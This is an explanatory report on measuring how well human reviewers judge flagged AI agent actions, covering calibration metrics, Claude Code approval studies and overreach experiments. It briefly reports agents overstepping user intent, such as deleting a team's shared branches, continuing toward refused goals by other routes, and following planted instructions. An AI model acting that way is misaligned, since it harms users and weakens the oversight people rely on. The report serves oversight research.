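# Calibration of human reviewers who approve or reject flagged AI actions

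## The approval decision and what calibrated confidence means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and call other software, often for many steps without a person stepping in. Most of those steps are harmless, but a few could delete work, leak a password or take down a service. The software around an agent therefore commonly holds certain actions, called flagged actions, until a person, called the reviewer, approves or rejects them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. The approval prompt is one of the simplest forms of this oversight.

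The reviewer also has some sense, stated or not, of how likely each decision is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the decisions are right. For example, a reviewer who is 80% sure of each of a hundred decisions and gets about eighty right is well calibrated. Good decisions don't guarantee good calibration, because a reviewer can decide well and have no idea which few decisions were bad.

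### One command, from proposal to result

The AI company Anthropic keeps an internal log of occasions when its coding agent, Claude Code, went further than the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and it may exist only on a developer's own machine or on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

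Whether a person sees such a command before it runs depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first checks deny rules, which block the command, then ask rules, which prompt the user, and then allow rules, which let it run. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. If no rule matches, the session's permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt for most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *permission modes* page explains that in auto mode, read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder go ahead, while nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action in the user's place.

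Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users still get prompts, but far fewer. An ask rule always triggers a prompt, and the software also goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Suppose the developer in the branch story has an ask rule for every command that starts with `git push`, which is the usual way to delete a branch on a server. The agent's command matches the rule, so a prompt appears. A Claude Code prompt shows a short description, the command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer yes or no, and many prompts also offer a yes that covers similar commands in future.

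If the developer picks yes, the command runs and deletes the branches from the server for the whole team. If the developer picks no, the command does not run. A plain no generally ends the agent's turn, but if the developer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working, possibly towards the same end by another route. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had refused several requests, then watched the agent continue without asking and felt that it had worked around the refusals.

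The reviewer decides with little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands but not what they will do to the files. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In the branch case, the developer might see a pattern but not the branches it matches, and would almost certainly not see who is still using them.

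Nor does the command reveal why the agent produced it. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions:

- The agent is overeager: it understands the goal and oversteps what the user would allow.
- It makes an honest mistake about what the action will affect.
- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read.
- The agent is pursuing a goal of its own.

The text on the screen could be identical in all four.

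### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Judging whether the developer decided well requires a standard for which actions should be rejected. "Harmful action" here means a flagged action that should be rejected by whatever standard a given study uses, and the standards differ. Anthropic's classifier treats an action as unauthorised if the user never asked for it, even if it relates to the user's goal. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) divides actions into "required" ones and "overreach". The mass deletion probably counts as harmful by either standard, and would even if every deleted branch turned out to be abandoned.

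With the label fixed, each decision lands in one of four boxes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | The harm does not happen | The harm goes through |
| **Acceptable action** | Useful work stops for no reason | Useful work goes ahead |

This layout matches the one used in signal detection theory, which studies how people detect a faint signal in background noise. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to human oversight, as does *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), in which the overseer looks for cues that something is going wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models in the reviewer's role, counts a rejected error as a "hit" and a rejected correct item as a "false alarm". Approving a harmful action is then a "miss". Approving a harmless action is a "correct rejection" in the theory's standard terms, a confusing name here because the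 reviewer has approved the action.

The table gives four rates, which we can define with an invented example. A reviewer handles 200 flagged actions, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 5%. The reviewer rejects 6 of the 10 harmful actions, for a catch rate of 60%, and 19 of the 190 acceptable ones, for a false rejection rate of 10%. The reviewer approves the other 175, so the approval rate is 87.5%.

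This reviewer is right 177 times in 200, or 88.5% of the time. Someone who approves everything without reading is right 190 times, or 95%, but catches nothing. When harm is rare, approving everything can produce higher accuracy than reviewing each action, so the catch rate and the false rejection rate have to be read together. The approval rate is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten prompts, but that rate could result from careless reviewers or from a queue with very little wrong in it.

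The base rate of harmful actions is a property of the queue, so the same agent doing the same work will produce one rate if every test run triggers a prompt and another if a classifier has already approved the routine commands. Filtering may not always raise the share of harmful actions. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's own systems, so a prompt that follows three blocks may well concern an ordinary action.

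Rejections are also harder to check than approvals. An approved action runs, so its effects may come to light, but a rejected action has no effects to observe. Unless someone already knows the right answer, the reviewer who rejects 25 actions doesn't find out which 6 would have done damage.

### Accurate, calibrated, and able to tell good decisions from bad

People tend to confuse three separate abilities when they use "confident" and "right" loosely. Accuracy is how often the decisions are correct. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches how often they are correct. Confidence discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is whether confidence is higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often conflate this last ability with a person's general tendency to feel sure. Someone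 can be highly confident in general but no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Four imaginary reviewers, each with 100 decisions, show how the abilities come apart.

| Reviewer | Right on | Stated confidence | What the confidence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 60% every time | Accurate, but badly underconfident |
| Ben | 70 | 70% every time | Calibrated, but silent on which 30 are wrong |
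| Carla | 70 | 100% on 50 decisions (45 right), 95% on the other 50 (25 right) | Ranks her decisions usefully, but far too sure |
| Dev | 70 | 90% on 50 decisions (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | Calibrated, and ranks his decisions usefully |

Ben, Carla and Dev could have made the same decisions on the same prompts, and a log of their approvals and rejections would then show no difference between them. Ana's case is also recognised. *I know that I know* describes people who are very good at a task without realising it and therefore report low confidence.

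Researchers also use "calibrated" in a looser sense. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a person counts as calibrated if they believe they got 75% of a set of questions right and they did. This check covers a whole session at once, so a reviewer could pass it by reporting 90% confidence on half the prompts and 60% on the other half while being right on 75% of each, because the errors cancel. Under the stricter check, decisions made with 90% confidence must be right 90% of the time, and those made with 60% confidence must be right 60% of the time.

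The three abilities aren't fully independent. Fleming and Lau consider a person who is guessing in a two-way choice. Half the answers will be correct by luck, but the person has no information that distinguishes them from the wrong ones. A person needs some skill at the task before their confidence can track whether their answers are correct.

A reviewer's confidence that an action is harmful is different from their confidence that rejecting it was the better choice. The reviewer with 200 actions rejected 25, of which only 6 were harmful. If calibrated, that reviewer would put the chance of being right at about 98% when approving and about 24% when rejecting. Rejecting an action with a 24% chance of being harmful can still be sensible, since a needless refusal may delay work by a minute and a deleted branch may delay it by a week. Researchers who ask reviewers how confident they are therefore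 have to make clear which kind of confidence they mean.

### What reviewers do with their confidence

Claude Code users don't have to state how sure they are when they answer a permission prompt, but their confidence determines what they do before answering. Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about permission requests and found that habits vary widely. Some practitioners read each request carefully, others skim or look only at the named file or the command, and some click through. When an agent requests permission to delete something, one interviewee asks it why and, if the deletion is justified, prefers to do it by hand. Another has a second agent check the first one's conclusions.

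Doubt moves people from quick habits to slower ones, such as looking for more information or asking a colleague. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* describes low confidence as a prompt to gather more information before committing, whether or not the first answer was correct. Overconfidence may cut that search short and leave a wrong choice uncorrected. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, decision-makers who are more confident than their ability warrants seek less advice from both people and AI systems.

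Suppose the four imaginary reviewers work through a real queue and must stop and check whenever they are less than 80% sure. Ana checks everything and gets little else done. Ben also checks everything, because his confidence is always 70%, so he can't use it to find the prompts that need attention. Carla checks nothing, since her confidence never drops below 95%. Dev checks half his decisions, and that half contains 25 of his 30 mistakes. The practical value of calibration is mostly in helping reviewers choose which decisions to check.

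Confidence about one action can also lead a user to approve later ones in advance. A user who feels sure about a shell command can choose the answer that stops Claude Code from asking about similar commands, and the software usually saves that choice as a rule for later sessions in the same repository. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. For the same reason, repeated approval may not show that the user's confidence is well founded.

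### Three older settings that supply evidence

Coding agents are new, and their approval prompts don't record how confident the reviewer was, so much of what researchers know about reviewers and their confidence comes from other settings.

Hospitals have the longest experience with approval prompts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may show a warning about an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. Overriding corresponds to approving a flagged action. The situation closely resembles agent review because the warnings frequently interrupt other work and the harm rarely occurs. But the doctor is reconsidering their own decision, whereas a coding agent's reviewer is judging a step that a machine chose.

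Content moderators decide whether posts on a platform stay up or come down. Like reviewers of AI actions, they work through a queue filled partly by automated classifiers and make a yes-or-no decision on each item under a written policy. But moderators judge posts written by strangers, while the person approving an agent's command often gave the agent its task and may be the only one who knows what the instruction meant.

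Experiments on AI-assisted decisions come closest to measuring calibration directly. Participants see a case and an AI system's recommendation, give an answer, and in many designs rate their confidence. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, they rated it from one to five on every trial. As in agent review, the danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Experimenters know the right answer, so they can check every rating against it, which is rarely possible at work. However, the base rate is artificial, because experimenters usually make the AI's advice wrong often enough to collect plenty of errors. A developer may approve a hundred commands in an ordinary afternoon without encountering a harmful one.

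## How a reviewer's calibration is measured

To measure a reviewer's calibration, a researcher needs to know what the reviewer decided about each action, how sure the reviewer was, and whether the action was harmful. A log of approvals and rejections is not enough. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes this point about people who sign off on the work of AI research agents, because if the record contains only "accept" or "reject", work that someone examined looks the same as work that someone approved without examining.

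One study gives good reason to ask reviewers how sure they are instead of inferring their confidence from how long they take and how often they change their minds, which software already logs. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) used a similar behavioural measure to score 483 bookkeepers who check the categories that an AI model assigns to financial transactions. Fast, consistent reviewing with few second thoughts raised the score. Among bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions, it averaged 70.1 for a group whose corrections almost always stood, and 76.2 for a group whose corrections other reviewers overturned about 95% of the time. The outcome measure covers only corrections and ignores wrong categories that a bookkeeper approved.

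### Two reviewers with the same queue

To illustrate the measures, suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 flagged actions, 4 of which are harmful. Reviewer A approves all of them and says each time that he is 96% sure he is right. Reviewer B rejects 9 actions, 3 of them harmful, and approves the other 91.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
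| Acceptable actions rejected | 0 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Right decisions | 96 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

A is the more accurate of the two, though most people would rather have B looking after their servers.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies how confident people are in their own judgement when an AI system advises them, and describes the usual way to check whether that confidence matches their accuracy. The researcher sorts decisions into bins by stated confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, then calculates the average confidence and the share of correct decisions in each bin. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident person's lie below it, and an underconfident person's lie above it.

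Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here N is the number of decisions and nₖ is the number in bin k, so a bin with more decisions counts for more. In the earlier example, Carla's confidence exceeded her accuracy by 10 percentage points on half her decisions and by 45 on the other half. Her ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.275, so her confidence differs from her accuracy by 27.5 percentage points on average.

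Reviewer A's diagram has a single point, at 96% confidence and 96% accuracy. His ECE is zero, so he is perfectly calibrated, but he catches no bad actions. He could have got this score by knowing the base rate and never reading a prompt. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is useful.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened:

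Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, pᵢ is the probability that the person gave for an event, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The event can be "my decision was right" or "this action is harmful". A lower score is better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains that the expected score is lowest when people state the true probabilities, so shading an answer up or down doesn't help on average. Stating a probability 10 percentage points away from the true one adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

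For reviewer A, each of the 96 right decisions contributes (0.96 − 1)² = 0.0016 and each of the 4 wrong ones contributes 0.96² = 0.9216. The total is 3.84, and dividing by the 100 decisions gives a Brier score of 0.0384. The score is the same if A states the probability of harm, which for him is always 4%.

Suppose B also gives calibrated probabilities of harm, 1/3 for each of the 9 actions she rejects and 1/91 for each of the 91 she approves. The rejected actions contribute 3 × (2/3)² + 6 × (1/3)² = 2. The approved ones contribute (90/91)² + 90 × (1/91)², or about 0.99. Her Brier score is therefore about 0.030. If she gave rounder probabilities of 40% and 2% instead, her score would still round to 0.030.

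The score splits into three parts, following a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Murphy:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (pₖ − ȳₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (ȳₖ − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Each group k contains the actions that received the same stated probability pₖ. The share of them that turned out harmful is ȳₖ, and ȳ is the share for the whole queue. Calibration error is similar to ECE but averages the squared gaps between pₖ and ȳₖ instead of the absolute gaps. Forecasters call it "reliability", which is confusing because zero is the best value. Resolution is high when the share of harmful actions differs a lot between groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes the same decomposition in terms of variance, where uncertainty is the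 variance of the outcomes and resolution is the variance of the outcome rate across stated probabilities.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0384 |
| Reviewer B | 0 | 0.0085 | 0.0384 | 0.0299 |

Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, so B's advantage comes entirely from resolution. The uncertainty term equals the score of someone who always gives the base rate, as A does. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* uses this score as a benchmark, by which probabilities are useful only if resolution is larger than calibration error.

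In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was cancerous. Half of the cells were cancerous, so the uncertainty term was 0.25. In the first phase, the novices classified about 70% of cells correctly, but their average calibration error was around 0.065 and their average resolution was between 0.047 and 0.059. By those figures, their probabilities scored slightly worse than if they had answered "50%" for every picture.

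The Brier score has two weaknesses that matter when harm is rare. Hoessly warns against comparing scores between datasets in which the event occurs at different rates. And if only 1% of actions were harmful, someone who approved everything and was always 99% sure would score 0.0099, about a third of B's score, despite having no skill. Ranking reviewers by Brier score therefore requires that they see the same actions, or at least a similar mix.

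The Brier score's other weakness is that it barely penalizes overconfidence about rare harm. If reviewer A were 100% sure every time that the action was harmless, his score would worsen only from 0.0384 to 0.0400. A reviewer who put the chance of harm at 10% every time would do worse, at 0.0420. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from cases like this that nobody should use the score to evaluate forecasts. That seems too strong, since the true probability still gets the best expected score. But a low Brier score is weak evidence that a reviewer takes rare dangers seriously.

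### Area under the curve

Calibration error and resolution both depend on the numbers people state. The area under the curve, or AUC, depends only on how those numbers rank the decisions. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, define it for confidence as the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

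AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The type 2 ROC curve plots the share of right decisions made with high confidence against the share of wrong decisions made with high confidence, using each confidence level in turn as the cutoff for "high". An area under the curve of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which decisions are right, and an area of 1 means that it separates right from wrong decisions perfectly. Fleming and Lau prefer this area to an ordinary correlation because a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't distort it.

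Li and Steyvers also warn that machine learning researchers usually use "AUC" for a different measure, which is how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. For reviewers, that version measures whether harmful actions get a higher probability of harm than acceptable ones. The queue has 4 × 96 = 384 pairs of one harmful and one acceptable action. B gives the harmful action the higher probability in 270 pairs, ties in 108 and gets the order wrong in 6. Ties count as half, so her AUC for harm is (270 + 54) / 384, or about 0.84. A gives every action the same probability, so all his pairs are ties and his AUC is 0.5.

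### Sensitivity, threshold and meta-d′

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability from their caution. It assumes that every action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that the impression is stronger on average for harmful actions, though the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects an action when the impression is stronger than some threshold. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the catch rate and the false rejection rate are enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, which in this report's terms are:

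d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, c, is zero midway between the centres and positive when the reviewer requires more evidence than at that point to reject an action.

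Reviewer B's catch rate is 75% and her false rejection rate is 6.25%, so her sensitivity, d′, is 0.67 + 1.53, or about 2.2, and c is about 0.43. If she became more cautious without getting better at spotting harm, d′ would stay the same and c would fall. To catch 90% of harmful actions at the same sensitivity, she would have to reject about 17 of the 96 acceptable ones instead of 6. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is and how rare harmful actions are.

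Benk and Miller's own experiment shows why researchers should measure the threshold separately. They had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, with several kinds of AI help or none. Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received an AI recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked without help.

Researchers could measure people's insight into their own decisions with the AUC for confidence, but it rises when the task gets easier, so it can overstate a skilled reviewer's insight. Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need for their confidence ratings to separate right from wrong decisions as well as the reviewer's ratings do. Dividing meta-d′ by the reviewer's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence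 behind the decisions is lost when the person rates their confidence. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* still recommends the M-ratio as a default measure, but cautions against assuming that a value below 1 always reflects lost information. It also recommends relatively easy tasks, because the estimates become unstable when d′ is low.

### Asking for the probability of harm

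B rejects 9 actions that she thinks are probably acceptable, which can be sensible when a miss is costly. To see how costly it has to be, suppose that approving a harmful action costs k times as much as rejecting an acceptable one. Rejecting is the cheaper choice on average whenever

probability of harm > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 20, the reviewer should reject anything with more than about a 4.8% chance of harm. A's four misses then add up to a loss of 80 units, while B's one miss and six false rejections add up to 26. Given her probabilities, B's choices are the best available for any k between 2 and 90.

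This makes "How confident are you in your decision?" a bad question to ask on its own, because B could honestly answer 33%, her confidence that the action is harmful, or 95%, her confidence that rejecting it was sensible. If a researcher scores the 95% against whether the action was harmful, B's Brier score rises from 0.030 to about 0.064. She then looks badly overconfident and scores worse than A, who did nothing.

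Measuring confidence in the decision can also make a reviewer look better than they are. In this queue, a reviewer who rejects every fourth action without reading it might make 25 rejections, 1 of them harmful, and 75 approvals, 3 of them harmful. If they know the base rate and report 4% confidence in each rejection and 96% in each approval, their calibration is perfect and their AUC for confidence is about 0.94, higher than B's 0.91. Their AUC for harm is 0.5, because they think every action is equally likely to be harmful. Hardly anyone would report 4% confidence in their own decision, but the example shows how much of the AUC for confidence can come from the choice of what to reject. Fleming and Lau make the general point that the decision threshold affects this AUC.

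Reviewers should therefore give the probability that the action is harmful, as the novices in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* did for cancer cells. It is still worth asking separately how confident they are in their decision. B might put the chance of harm at 30% both for a script she read line by line and for one she skimmed, and only her confidence rating would show that she wants someone else to look at the second script.

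### Rare harm, coarse scales and thin bins

All of B's results about harm depend on four actions, so the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate is wide, from about 19% to 99%. Her d′ would have been 1.5 instead of 2.2 if she had missed one more, and infinite if she had caught all four, because z(100%) has no finite value.

Researchers usually deal with rates of 0% and 100% by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* calls this the log-linear rule, and *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people guessing which of their teammates are AI systems. The rule can give badly wrong results when harmful actions are rare. For reviewer A, the corrected catch rate is 0.5/5, or 10%, and the corrected false rejection rate is 0.5/97,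 or about 0.5%. A therefore gets a d′ of about 1.3 despite rejecting nothing, compared with 2.0 for B after the same correction. If the queue had held 50 harmful and 50 acceptable actions, A's corrected d′ would correctly have been zero.

The AUC has a similar problem, because it needs at least one case of each kind. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had to leave out participants who got every answer right or every answer wrong, which removed 64 of the 146 people in its control group from that analysis. An AUC for the probability of harm can't be computed for a batch with no harmful actions. At a base rate of 4%, about 44% of batches of 20 actions will have none.

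Many studies ask people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Nobody can check whether a 4 was too high, because no set accuracy rate corresponds to a 4. Fleming and Lau contrast these ratings with stated probabilities, where judgments given a probability of 0.7 should be right 70% of the time. Ratings can still show discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers working with a coding agent rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first round, the average was 4.30 when they had fixed a hidden defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. This small gap suggests poor discrimination.

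Confidence ratings can be converted into probabilities if the reviewer has made enough decisions. Li and Steyvers took data from 145 people who had each labelled 200 images and rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. They replaced each rating with the person's accuracy at that confidence level. The resulting numbers help in deciding whom to trust on a given image, but they can't be used to test whether the person was calibrated, because the method makes them match the person's accuracy.

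Participants in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* often rounded their percentages to the nearest 5 or 10, so many answers fell exactly on the boundary between two bins. The researchers calculated the results once with those answers in the lower bin and once with them in the upper bin, then averaged the two. Rounding matters more in a queue where the honest answer is usually between 0% and 5%, because a reviewer who rounds to the nearest 10 will answer 0% for most actions, which implies no chance of error.

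The same experiment used five bins of equal width. With agent actions, nearly every judgement would fall in the lowest bin, from 0% to 20%. Answers of 2% and 18% would share that bin, so their errors could cancel out, just as they can when a researcher checks only the average for a whole session.

The bins with the most suspicious actions hold very few decisions. If a bin holds 9 actions that each have a true 1/3 chance of being harmful, and the reviewer correctly states that probability, there is still about a 29% chance that at most one or at least five will turn out harmful. Luck alone will produce an average gap of about 12 percentage points between the stated and observed rates. Since expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the sizes of these gaps regardless of direction, a well-calibrated reviewer with a short record will tend to look miscalibrated.

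One way round the bins is to fit a single curve to all the judgements. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses a model with two parameters:

log-odds of the event = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. An α below 1 means that the person's probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%. The novices started at an α of about 0.28. Ignoring β, this means that a cell they called 90% likely to be cancerous had about a 65% chance of being so. Fitting two parameters takes less data than estimating five bins, but it still requires enough events. The novices saw 50 cancerous cells in their first 100 pictures. At a base rate of 4%, a reviewer would have to review about 1,250 flagged actions to see as many harmful ones.

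## What people catch and miss when they approve agent actions

Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so researchers can use a seeded test to measure how many a reviewer catches. They place a case with a known answer in the queue and see how the reviewer handles it. Anthropic published the results of a large seeded test in August 2026.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The caption on Anthropic's chart of the results calls them "paid developers". They knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

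The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the command would appear, so the testers who had already answered fifty prompts when they saw it may have clicked faster from the start.

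Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts, and without that false rejection rate nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). Real users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. After fifty prompts it would have been about 0.2, and they would have rejected dangerous commands only slightly more often than harmless ones.

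The study may understate what people can do. Anthropic was testing its own product, a week before it began making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were supposed to be obvious.

The setup also removed users' main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what they meant. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Users would often know that they hadn't agreed. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects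 do catch some overreach. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How much a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people rejected. The other figures are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
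| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 937 and the person alone 143, so adding the person to the classifier would have stopped only six more.

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A second reviewer helps most when they notice different things from the first, but the commands the classifier missed were also unusually hard for people to catch, perhaps because they looked less dangerous.

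This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a classifier. They might do better with fewer prompts to answer. But even if they had caught 17% of the 116, as testers did early in a session, the total would have risen only to about 957, or 91%.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people who prefer manual approval may give their agents different work. It also doesn't measure how common such actions are in unflagged sessions.

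### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it, because the share of prompts that people reject depends on three things:

rejection rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false rejection rate

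Many combinations give a rejection rate of 3%. Each row below describes an invented queue of 1,000 prompts in which the reviewer rejects 30.

| Harmful actions in the queue | Harmful actions rejected | Acceptable actions rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 100% |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| 100 | 14 | 16 | 14% |

The second reviewer is perfect, and the third does no better than rejecting prompts at random. Knowing the base rate at least gives an upper limit on the catch rate. For example, if 10% of prompts were harmful, people who reject 3% of all prompts could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones.

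Automated reviewers can also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an AI reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and must ask before acting outside it. In a snapshot that OpenAI gives as an illustration, Codex made 720 such requests and the AI reviewer approved 713, or 99%, a rate that fatigue can't explain. The same reviewer rejected about 90% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. If it does equally well on real requests, no more than about 1% of the 720 were harmful, and a person who approved 99% of the same requests might have been doing an excellent job.

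Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users examine plans more closely than prompts. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

The 97% figure also leaves out everything that users have approved in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

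### Actions that go beyond what the user asked for

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* scripts every action, so the base rate is known. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. They all faced the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

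Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or refused each action. For others, an AI model allowed some actions and left the rest for them to decide. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| Design | People | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
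|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model decides or asks | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, though their queue was very different, with overreach making up 39% of the actions. They refused about 6% of the required actions. Pooling everyone's decisions gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 0.7, so they could tell overreach from required actions fairly well and leaned towards approval. They took about eight seconds per action on average.

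The AI model blocked nothing itself and sent participants all seven overreaching actions, along with three required ones, so 70% of the prompts in this group concerned overreach. Removing the routine prompts didn't lead people to catch more overreach.

The group that wrote rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

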